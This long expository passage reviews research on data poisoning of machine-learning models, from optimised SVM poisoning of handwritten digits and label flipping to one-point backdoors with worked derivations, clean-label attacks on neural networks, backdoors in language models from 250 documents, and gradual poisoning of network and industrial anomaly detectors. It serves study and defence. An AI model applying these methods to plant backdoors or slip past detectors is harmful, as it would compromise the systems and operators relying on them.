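The researchers first tried the method on a problem small enough to check by brute force. They drew points in a plane from two bell-shaped distributions with centres 3 units apart, using 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. The classes overlap so little that the best possible line between them would misclassify about 2.6 per cent of points. The researchers switched the label of one random point and let gradient ascent move it. For comparison, they trained a separate SVM with that point at each of many positions across a square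 10 units wide, and mapped the resulting validation loss and error rate.

With a linear SVM, the loss kept rising with distance, so the false point ended up in a corner of the smaller square to which the researchers had confined it. The pump's extreme temperature did its damage in the same way. The researchers then repeated the test with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity that fades with distance and allows curved boundaries. A very distant point has almost no effect on such an SVM. The ascent stopped inside the region, at the position that caused the highest error rate on the map. The maps also showed that the hinge loss was a good stand-in for the error rate.

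### One altered digit

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 features with values between 0 and 1. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. For each pair, they drew 100 training images and 500 validation images at random and measured the final error rate on MNIST's separate test images.

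In the first pair, the false image began as a 7 labeled "1". As the attack went on, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. The lower part of a 9 labeled "8" grew rounder, and a 4 labeled "0" gained a ring of noise around its edge. Each image became a blurred mixture of its two digits that people also find confusing.

In the example runs, the SVM's error rate rose from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Each run started with a genuine image with the wrong label, so the lower figures already include the effect of an ordinary labelling mistake, and the rise came from changing the image's pixels.

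### How far the one-image result goes

One false image among 101 is about 1 per cent of the training set, so the result does not show that a single image can ruin a classifier trained on thousands. Biggio, Nelson and six others returned to the experiment in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) and explained that each single-image result was the best of five attempts from different starting images. An attacker with a validation set could realistically do the same, but the results do not show how well a typical attempt works. When the researchers averaged over many random training sets and made no restarts, the attacker had to control at least 4–6 per cent of the training data to reach the same error rates, which means adding about four to six false images to 100 genuine ones. Results also varied widely between runs, which the researchers attributed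 to the small training and validation sets.

The small training set probably helped the attack in another way. A false point has the most effect in directions where the genuine data vary little, and a hundred images can vary in at most 99 of the 784 independent directions in pixel space. Larger training sets leave fewer directions with little or no variation.

Suya and colleagues criticise early evaluations for relying on heavily reduced versions of the 1-and-7 data. In their own tests with 3 per cent of false points, a linear SVM's error rate on these two digits rose from 1.2 to only 3.6 per cent. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang likewise found in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that attacks on the 1-and-7 data had little effect when the learner first removed outliers. But in the same study, 3 per cent of false data raised the error rate of a film review classifier from 12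 to 23 per cent.

Software tutorials that use the 2012 method give modest results as well. SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* adds 20 optimised points to 100 genuine ones, which lowers the accuracy of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 94 to 88 per cent. A tutorial for ART, a library of attacks and defences, adds one optimised point to 68 measurements of iris flowers. The boundary visibly moves but accuracy stays the same, although with only ten test flowers a real change could easily go undetected.

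The 2012 experiment also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the training data, which Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic. They suggested that a real attacker could collect similar data and plan the attack on a stand-in classifier, but they did not test this. Cinà and colleagues cite later work in which attacks planned this way did work against the real classifier, provided that the stand-in was about as complex.

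The label is harder for an attacker to control when someone else assigns it, as spam recipients do in the 2012 paper's example. The final digit images look somewhat like the digits on their labels, so a person might conceivably label a few of them as the attacker wants. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not include human labellers.

For handwritten digits, the pixels are the features, so an attacker who has found the best features has also found the image to submit. For the pump, an attacker would still have to produce a sound that gives exactly the right vibration strength and frequency after the sensor signal is filtered and sampled. Biggio and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem and do not solve it.

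### The nested problem for other classifiers and data

Researchers are still working on the bilevel problem. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. They replaced the learner's problem with its optimality condition, much as the 2012 attack does, so that a solver can search for the false points and the resulting classifier together. The attacker could choose any feature values within the observed range, and the labels alternated between the two classes.

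The damage again depended heavily on the data. Adding one false point for every 20 genuine ones reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points for breast biopsies, 2.7 for radar echoes from the ionosphere, 13.2 for banknotes and 26.0 for spam. A small training set was neither necessary nor sufficient for serious damage. The radar classifier had only about 105 genuine training points, yet five false ones did little harm, while the spam classifier had about 1,380 and was badly damaged by 69 false ones.

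Raising the share of false points to 20 per cent hardly lowered accuracy any further on the spam data, but on the banknote data the loss grew to 28.7 percentage points. Costa and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the differences, including how far the clean points lie from the boundary, but their experiments did not separate the effects of each. No small change would make any of these attacks stronger, but a quite different attack might do more damage, and the study also shows how hard it is to prove that none exists.

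### A shortcut for linear classifiers

The attacker may not need to solve the bilevel problem. Cinà and colleagues tested a much simpler attack on linear classifiers, which places each false point where one class's examples are densest and labels it as another class. The two classes then overlap, and no straight boundary can separate them. To find the dense region, the attacker needs only a sample of similar data, not the training set or the classifier's parameters. The attack also requires no retraining.

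The method estimates density by adding up bell-shaped bumps centred on the sampled examples. It saves more time by building each false image as a weighted mixture of a few real ones. Fifteen real images were enough for MNIST, so the computer had to choose 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values.

In a two-dimensional example, the densest region was far from the most harmful position found by solving the bilevel problem. Even so, the shortcut did about as much damage as the 2012 method, and sometimes more, when Cinà and colleagues tested both on SVMs. They trained the SVMs on 400 images of 4s and 0s, or of 9s and 8s, and added false images until these made up 20 per cent of the training set. The shortcut took about 11 seconds to produce 100 false images, while the older method took between 123 and 168 seconds.

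The time difference was far greater for logistic regression on colour photographs, where the shortcut took less than 9 seconds and a bilevel attack took about 1.8 to 4.9 hours.

Both methods did more damage when C was 100 than when it was 1. This fits the optimality conditions, in which C is the greatest weight any one point can have, so a larger C lets each false point affect the classifier more. The study concerns attacks with many false points, so it does not show that the shortcut can match the 2012 result with a single image. But it does show that defenders cannot rely on a lack of computing power or inside knowledge to stop an attacker who can insert enough mislabelled points. Points in the densest part of a class may also be harder to spot as outliers than points at the edge of the permitted range.

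### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can change labels but not features faces another version of the same problem. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) looked for the most harmful set of label flips for an SVM. Finding that set exactly is generally computationally intractable, so they compared several approximate methods with flipping labels at random, nearest to the boundary, or farthest from it.

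In one test with 200 artificial training points and a curved boundary, flipping 20 well-chosen labels raised the error rate from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent. The researchers also tested their methods on five real data sets, using 500 points from each. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels with these methods raised the error rate close to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing between two equally common classes. With random flips or the simple rules, the error rate hardly reached 30 per cent.

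A kernel that limits the effect of distant points did not help here. Earlier work had recommended such kernels against extreme feature values, but an attacker who flips labels does not change the features. In the artificial tests, the kernel's flexible boundary could even increase the damage, because well-chosen label flips can bend it.

### Random label flips in larger training sets

Random label flips are a useful baseline because they require no knowledge of the classifier. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested them on training sets of 8,000 images, 80 times as many as in the 2012 experiment. They used all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing pictures in the same format. They gave 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images a random wrong label and measured accuracy on 2,000 clean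 test images.

They compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest that combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Data and classifier | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
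| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

On MNIST, 400 random mislabelled images lowered the linear SVM's accuracy by less than 3 points, while a single optimised image lowered the accuracy of the 2012 SVMs by at least 10 points in the chosen runs. The two results cannot be compared directly because the 2012 experiment had two classes instead of ten, a far smaller training set and an attacker who could choose every pixel.

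Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective only if it raises the error rate by more than the fraction of data poisoned. Of the 18 results in the table, only the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST with 5 per cent of labels flipped meets that standard, by less than a percentage point.

The random forest lost less than 1 point in every case. Each tree in a typical random forest learns from a different random sample of the training data, so the other trees tend to outvote mistakes that one tree learns from false labels. This robustness may not extend to well-chosen flips, which the study did not test.

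Small differences in the table mean little. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, and with 2,000 test images, chance can shift each accuracy figure by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. That may be why the random forest on Fashion-MNIST appears to lose less accuracy with 20 per cent of labels false than with 5 per cent.

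## Targeted attacks that need only one training point

The attackers in the digit experiments wanted to cause as many errors as possible, which usually took more than one false point in training sets of realistic size. An attacker with a narrower goal, such as planting a backdoor or changing the prediction for one chosen input, needs only a single training point under some conditions.

### A backdoor from a single point

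Peinemann and colleagues proved that one training point can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier or a simple neural network, even if the attacker has seen none of the other training points. Earlier proofs of one-point backdoors assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set or the exact distribution it was drawn from. Proofs for attackers who knew less required more poisoned points, in some cases a fixed share of the training set.

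The attacker picks a direction in feature space, given by a unit vector u, and a length r. The false point is x_p = r·u, with the label +1 standing for whichever answer the backdoor should produce. Training on this point changes the classifier's weights. Later, the attacker adds a multiple of x_p, the trigger, to any input for which he wants that answer.

To choose r and the trigger, he needs to know:

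- an upper limit R on the length of the clean training points
- the number n of training points
- the type of model, the learning algorithm and the constant C, which weights the training loss against regularisation (the surcharge for large weights)
- a limit B on the size of the scores that the trained model gives.

These are summary facts, so the attacker does not need any training records. They may still be hard to get. An outsider could perhaps work out R from a sensor's data sheet, and popular software sets C to 1 by default, but n and B are usually private. If the attacker overestimates n, R or B, the attack still works, but it needs a longer false point or a stronger trigger.

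### A direction that clean data never use

The proof is simplest when every clean point has a value of exactly zero along u. For example, u could be a pixel that is black in every image or an unconnected sensor channel. It could also be a combination of features. If two thermometers always agree, the difference between their readings is an unused direction, even though each reading varies.

The learner minimises the same quantity as the SVM in the digit experiments, but without an offset b:

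½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f·xᵢ)

We can split the weights f into a part g perpendicular to u and a part a·u along it. Clean points have no component along u, so their scores depend only on g. The false point has no component in any other direction, so its score is ra. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + a². The whole expression therefore separates into two sums that share no unknowns:

[½‖g‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g·xᵢ)] + [½a² + C · max(0, 1 − ra)]

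The first bracket covers only the clean points. It is the same problem the learner would have solved without the false point, so neither g nor any clean prediction changes.

The second bracket determines how strong the imprint is. Increasing a reduces the false point's loss at a rate of Cr, while the regularisation term grows at a rate of a. Their sum falls until a reaches Cr or the false point's score reaches 1, at a = 1/r, where its loss is zero. So a is the smaller of Cr and 1/r. If r is greater than 1/√C, then a = 1/r and the false point scores exactly 1. Adding the trigger B·x_p to any input then raises its score by B. Since no clean input scores below −B, every input with the trigger gets the attacker's answer.

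If the learner sums the losses as above, the result does not depend on the number of training points, n, so one false point works as well among a million clean points as among a hundred. Many learners average the losses instead, which makes C shrink in proportion to 1/n. The required length of the false point then grows with the square root of n, so if the training set is 100 times larger, the false point must be ten times longer.

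Peinemann and colleagues tested the claim about clean predictions by adding an empty feature to their data and using it for the attack. On 100 random test inputs, the predictions of the clean and poisoned linear models matched to two decimal places. An offset would prevent exact separation because it would add to the scores of both the false point and the clean points.

### When clean data use every direction

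Real sensors are noisy, so few directions are perfectly empty. In the general case, the attacker picks a direction at random. If there are many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given data point. Let τ be a limit on how closely any clean point lines up with the false one, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The backdoor is certain to form if

r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

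The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the false point still scores less than 1 after training. It then still pulls on the weights, and all the pulls must balance at a minimum of the training objective. Measured along x_p, the false point pulls with strength Cr². The clean points can pull the other way with a combined strength of at most CnτRr, because each has length at most R and a cosine of at most τ with x_p. Regularisation also resists, with a strength equal to the false point's score, which is less than 1. If Cr² exceeds 1 + CnτRr, the pulls cannot balance, so the false point must score at least 1. Solving for r gives the bound, which reduces to 1/√C when τ is zero.

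For images of 784 pixels and a training set of 1,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that a random direction has a cosine below about 0.144 with every image. The bound then requires a false point with a length of about 144R. With 10,000 images, the required length is about 1,600R, so it grows slightly faster than the training set.

This is a worst case, in which every clean point falls short of the margin and pulls against the attacker. Many clean points exert no pull, and the rest partly cancel out. But the distance an attacker needs can still grow with the number of clean points. The pump's SVM had only one feature, so every genuine reading lined up with the attack, and a false reading 495 degrees from the midpoint only just outweighed them. With ten times as many genuine readings, the false one would have had to be about 4,900 degrees from the midpoint.

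The guarantee about clean predictions also weakens, from identical predictions to a bound on error. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned model's expected error on clean data is at most n/(n − 1) times its expected error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, where error means departure from the best possible model. For n = 1,000 points, the factor is about 1.001. The bound assures the attacker of low error on clean data only if training fits the mixture well.

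### From linear classifiers to ReLU networks

A ReLU network passes its input through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums and replaces every negative result with zero. Peinemann and colleagues extended their proof to these networks, provided that the network has no offsets, its layers are wide enough, its weights start out random, and training changes them only by a limited amount. The attacker must also know how sharply the network's output can change near the false point.

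During training, each training point pushes the network's output at x_p up or down. The size of the push depends on the point's current error and on how similar the point is to x_p in each layer. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the clean data, but ReLU layers reduce the angle between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 0.32 after one wide random layer and about 0.49 after two, according to the formula in the proof. Clean points therefore interfere with the false point more than they do in a linear model. The proof bounds this interference and gives a length at which the false point outweighs it.

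The trigger relies on the network having no offsets. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The output for x + αx_p is therefore α times the output for x_p + x/α. When α is large, x/α is tiny, so x_p + x/α is almost the same as the false point x_p, which the network has learned to label +1. A large enough α therefore makes the network label x + αx_p as +1, whatever the real input x is.

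### Tests on seven data sets

Peinemann and colleagues tried the attack on seven public data sets. Five were classification tasks: spam, phishing websites, forest types, handwritten digits and colour photographs. The other two involved predicting a number, either the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings or the age of abalone, a shellfish. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to about 50,000 points, and the linear models used C = 1. In every classification task, one false point made the model give the attacker's answer for every test input with the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases and not noticeably in others.

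Regression models are harder to manipulate than classifiers because the attacker wants the model to output an exact value, while a classifier's score only has to fall on the right side of the decision boundary. The proof for regression assumes that the attacker can query the poisoned model to tune the trigger. Without queries, the attacker had to guess the model's predictions from the labels, and the attack became less accurate.

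The false points could be much shorter than the proof requires. For spam, photographs and voice recordings, the false point was no longer than the longest clean point. Only the spam trigger stayed within that length, and the trigger for photographs was about four times as long. Even a short false point may look strange, because it can combine its features in a way that no clean point does.

### What a limited sensor range would allow

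Peinemann and colleagues explicitly excluded detection from their study, so they did not test whether an outlier filter or a range check would stop the attack. For an unused direction, we can work out the effect of a range limit from the formulas above. The attacker must fit both the false point and the trigger within the range, and the two are linked. The trigger's effect on the score is its length multiplied by the imprint a. The table is for C = 1 and an input that scores −3.

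| Length of the false point | Imprint a | Length of trigger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12 |

A false point affects the classifier most when its length is 1/√C. A shorter point has a weaker pull, and a longer one needs only a small weight to bring its score to 1. With a false point of length 1/√C, the trigger must be at least B/√C long to work on every input.

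A range limit can therefore let the false point through and still block the trigger. If the sensor is limited to 2 in this direction, a false point of length 1 fits, but the strongest possible trigger raises a score by only 2, so the backdoor works only for inputs that already score above −2. If the limit is 0.5, the best single point leaves an imprint of 0.5 and the trigger adds only 0.25, which would change few answers.

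An attacker can make up for a narrow range by adding more false points. Placing k copies of a point has the same effect as multiplying its C by k, so four copies halve both the best length and the trigger it requires. With the limit at 0.5, four copies raise the trigger's effect from 0.25 to 1.

Limits on individual sensors give less protection when the false point's direction combines many sensors. A false point of length 1 spread evenly over 100 sensors changes each reading by only 0.1, but the attacker must then influence all 100 sensors twice. A random direction also requires lowering about half the readings, which is impossible for sensors already at their minimum of zero.

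Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker by knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training data, and by "leverage", the set of features the attacker can modify. They point out that limited leverage limits how far false points can shift the boundary, and that the features the attacker cannot modify may cancel out the effect of the others. An attacker who reaches only one of several sensors may therefore need to add more points.

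### Changing one chosen prediction

An attacker who wants to change the prediction for only one input, the target, does not need a trigger. Suciu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a malware detector to flag a competitor's harmless program. The attacker cannot alter the program, so evasion is impossible, but he may be able to shift the detector's decision boundary so that the program is classified as malware.

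An attacker who controls labels can add a copy of the target with the wrong label and wait for the classifier to memorise it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that correct labels do not always prevent this kind of attack. They studied transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network somebody else has trained, keeps all its layers except the last, and trains only a new last layer for the task. The fixed layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features.

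The attacker starts with a base image from the class that he wants the target to receive. He then looks for an image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

where φ(x) stands for the features of x, x_t is the target and x_b the base image. The first term brings the false image close to the target in the space of features. The second keeps it close to the base image in pixels, so that people still see the base image, and β sets the balance between the two. In one test, the false image looked like a dog and an honest labeller would call it a dog, but to the last layer it resembled a particular fish. When training moves the boundary to put the false image among the dogs, the fish goes with it.

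On the dog-and-fish task that Koh and Liang had used, the researchers attacked each of 1,099 test images with a single false training image and succeeded every time. The poisoned classifier's median confidence in its wrong answer was 99.6 per cent. Its accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 per cent. The attack still succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 steps out of 255.

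Shafahi and colleagues warn that such a perfect result is not typical. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the false one. As with the one-point backdoor, some directions are unused, because the 1,800 clean images leave at least 248 of the 2,048 dimensions empty. A new image usually has some component in those dimensions, and the false image copies the target's component. Retraining rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, but few other test images were classified differently.

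### Training the whole network

The attack became much harder when every layer could change. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They started from trained weights and continued training with the false images added. A single false frog image that shared its features with an airplane did not change how the network classified the airplane. The earlier layers adjusted until the false image had frog-like features again, while the airplane kept its own, and the final boundary barely moved.

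To prevent this separation, the researchers blended a copy of the target into each false image at 30 per cent opacity. They also made many false images from different base images, so that the network could not easily learn features that distinguished all of them from the target. With 50 false images, about 60 per cent of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53 per cent with random targets and 70 per cent with the airplanes that the network classified with the least confidence. The final boundary again hardly moved; instead, the false images had pulled the target's features into the other class.

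These attacks assumed that the attacker knew the network and its weights, though not the training data. The starting weights also gave the attack fixed features to target, but networks trained from random weights learn different features each time. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained that way. It approximates a solution to the bilevel problem that the 2012 attack on SVMs had solved with optimality conditions.

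### How well the attacks survive a change of setting

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated several attacks on image classifiers, then changed one detail at a time. The Poison Frogs method, with 50 false images, succeeded in 92 per cent of trials in a setting close to an original one. The rate fell to 51 per cent when the learner used data augmentation, a common practice that adds random flips and crops of the training images, and to 7 per cent when the researchers flipped the target image from left to right. The attack also succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on networks whose design differed from that of the network used to prepare the false images.

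They then built a common benchmark with 100 trials per test, in which false images made up 1 per cent of the training data and no pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. That meant 25 false images among 2,500 for transfer learning and 500 among 50,000 for training from random weights. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several false images. Witches' Brew alters images so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on a mislabelled target would.

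| Attack | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Training from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

The best attack depended on the setting, and none of those tested in transfer learning worked well against an unknown network. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods posed no practical threat, though some newer ones were concerning. The flipped image matters most for sensors because a sensor never records the same event in exactly the same way twice. If an attacker prepares a false training point for one expected reading, the real reading may differ too much for the attack to work. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker supplies the trigger, but he must still be able to reach the sensor at the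 time of the attack.

### The fewest labels that could change one prediction

These tests measure how often particular attacks succeed, but a better attack might exist. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure that does not depend on the attack. Their attacker can change labels but not features, and does not know how the learner trains its linear classifier. They define the robustness of a training set, for one target input, as the smallest number of labels that must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the target the attacker's answer. In one case, they found that changing the labels of two out of 1,404 handwritten digits was enough to get a 0 classified as a 4.

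Deciding whether the smallest number of label changes needed is below a given limit is NP-complete. A proposed set of changes is easy to check, but no known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other hard problems.

The proof translates one of those problems, called vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. In vertex cover, some dots are joined by lines, and the task is to choose as few dots as possible so that every line has a chosen dot on at least one end. Gupta and colleagues create a training point labelled −1 for each dot and one labelled +1 for each line. Each dot has its own feature, which equals 1 in that dot's point and in the points for lines that end there. The points for lines also share one extra feature. The target has only this extra feature, and the attacker wants the classifier to label it −1.

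Suppose the classifier has no offset. To label the target −1, it must have a negative weight on the extra feature. The point for a line can then score positive only if at least one of the line's two dots has a positive weight. But that weight gives the dot's own point a positive score, so the attacker must change that point's label from −1 to +1. The dots with changed labels therefore cover all the lines. In a triangle of three dots, the smallest cover has two dots, so the attacker must change two labels. Changing the label of a line's point instead never reduces the number of changes, because changing the label of one of its dots has the same effect.

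The published argument works only if the classifier has no offset. In the triangle, a classifier with a weight of 5 for each dot, 9 for the extra feature and an offset of −10 fits every original label and labels the target −1 without any changes. Adding all-zero points labelled +1 to the training set, more of them than there are dots, easily closes this gap. A negative offset would then misclassify too many points to ever help the attacker.

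### Upper and lower bounds

Because the exact number is hard to find, Gupta and colleagues calculate a range that must contain it. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target to the training set, all with the attacker's label, and train a linear classifier. If the classifier gives the target that label, they count the original training points it gets wrong. Changing those points' labels would make the classifier fit perfectly, so the minimum cannot be higher than this count.

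The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into small groups, finding the minimum number of label changes for each group with an exact solver, and adding up these minimums. The solver represents every label as a choice between "keep" and "change". Any classifier that works for the whole training set also works for each group, so it must require at least the minimum number of changes in each. The sum can therefore never exceed the true number, but it can be far too low, because a linear classifier can often fit every label and the target in a small group with many features without any changes. Such a group adds zero to the sum.

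The researchers tested 15 data sets, and the table gives averages over many targets for five of them. The last column shows the share of targets that received the attacker's answer after the researchers changed the labels in the upper bound and trained a new classifier.

| Data set | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
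| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 | 55% |
| Clothing, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The ranges are wide, and a lower bound near zero is almost useless to a defender. The upper bounds are more useful, but they show only that some linear classifier could give the attacker's answer, and training may not produce that classifier. For the digits, changing about 11 labels made such a classifier possible, yet retraining produced the attacker's answer for only 17 per cent of targets. The definition can also overstate how many labels an attacker must change, because it requires a classifier that fits every label. If no line separates the clean classes, some of the counted changes only relabel points that an ordinary classifier would get wrong anyway.

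Even so, an attacker who can only change labels has to work with the existing features and may need hundreds of points, whereas the one-point backdoor may need only one because the attacker can place it anywhere.

### The number of poisoned points and their fraction

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the poisoning fraction alone does not describe the size of an attack. When they kept it at 1 per cent and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend. If the training loss is a sum over points, the fraction does not matter at all along an unused direction, because the clean points have no effect there.

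*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in language models of every size trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents did not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, so the number of poisoned points may matter more than their fraction.

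How much data an attacker must poison seems to depend on the attacker's goal. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text without planting a backdoor. The language models trained on it predicted clean text less well, and the damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. More clean data dilutes the harm from this kind of indiscriminate poisoning.

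For backdoors, more clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network for classifying handwritten digits. They poisoned its training data with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and labelled 7. The data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the patch was added to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the trained network classified only 9.8 per cent of them as 7. This figure rose to 60.5 per cent when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data.

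In the first training set, every image of 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7. The network could learn to predict 7 from the shapes of those digits and largely ignore the patch. The extra images had the same shapes without the patch or the label 7, so the network had to use the patch to tell the two groups apart. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of these lowered the figure to 6.2 per cent, so the effect did not come from the amount of data alone.

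Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model of the effect. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants a and c describe how strongly regularisation resists attributing the label to the ordinary features and to the trigger. With the constants that the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 alongside 100,000 closely matching clean ones. As the clean data grow, the strength approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. For 500 of them, it can never exceed 0.25.

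The researchers call the model a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean data. The formula also leaves out a limit on dilution. In their tests on language models, the backdoor weakened again once the average training batch, the group of examples used for each update of the weights, contained fewer than one poisoned example.

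## False water-level readings in the training data of a plant's alarm system

The one-point backdoor works only if an unusual reading enters the training set. Plant operators often retrain their alarm systems on the plant's own sensor data, and a careful operator leaves out every reading that set off an alarm, which keeps out a single extreme value. An attacker may still get past this check in small steps, as Barreno and colleagues showed in 2006 for a detector with a spherical boundary.

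### Gradual poisoning of a traffic detector

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to a more realistic case, a detector that watches an internet backbone for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic.

The detector measures the traffic on every link of the network. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, picks out those patterns. As Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, explains, four directions were enough for Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. The detector raises an alarm when

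‖P(x − c)‖² > Q

where x lists the current traffic on each link, c is the average, P removes everything along the four main directions, and Q is the threshold.

PCA treats high variance as normal, which an attacker can exploit. To hide a later flood on one route, the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic along it during the training week. This increases the variance along that route and tilts the main directions towards it, so P removes more of the flood. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of simulated floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic at their own entry point raised this to 28 per cent by adding an average of 10 per cent to the traffic on the affected links. When the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, the detector missed 38 per cent.

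In the "Boiling Frog" version, which the researchers named after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heating water, the attacker starts with a little extra traffic and increases the amount by a fixed percentage each week. The operator retrains the detector weekly, after removing the traffic it flagged. But that detector learned from the previous week's poisoned traffic, so it tolerates slightly more each time. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that three weeks of 5 per cent growth gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of evading detection.

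The defence, also called Antidote, finds the directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance. This measure of spread is the median distance from the median, so a few extreme values hardly affect it, just as they hardly moved the pump's threshold once medians had replaced means. In one-week attacks with the same amount of extra traffic, attackers succeeded about half as often against Antidote as against the original detector. Nelson found that the two performed about equally well on clean data. The protection was only partial, because halving the 28 per cent success rate still leaves about 14 per cent, nearly four times the miss rate without poisoning.

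### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, extended the gradual attack to industrial plants. In these plants, sensors send readings to a controller, a small computer that operates the pumps and valves. A separate detector checks the same readings for signs of an attack. The detector must be retrained because plants change over time. The researchers cite an earlier study in which these changes made a detector trained on one recording from a test plant useless for a later recording from the same plant.

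Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, gives an example with four signals and 20 consecutive readings of each. The network compresses these 80 numbers into 53 and then expands them again. It can do this only by using regularities in the data, such as a tank's level rising while water flows in. The network trains only on normal readings, so it reproduces those accurately and makes larger errors on readings that break the usual pattern.

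The error at time t is the largest gap between any signal xⱼ and its reconstruction x̂ⱼ:

r(t) = maxⱼ |x̂ⱼ(t) − xⱼ(t)|

For example, if the sensor reports a tank level of 0.30 and the network reconstructs 0.05, the error is at least 0.25. The detector raises an alarm if the error stays above a threshold τ throughout a short time window, so a brief spike does not set it off.

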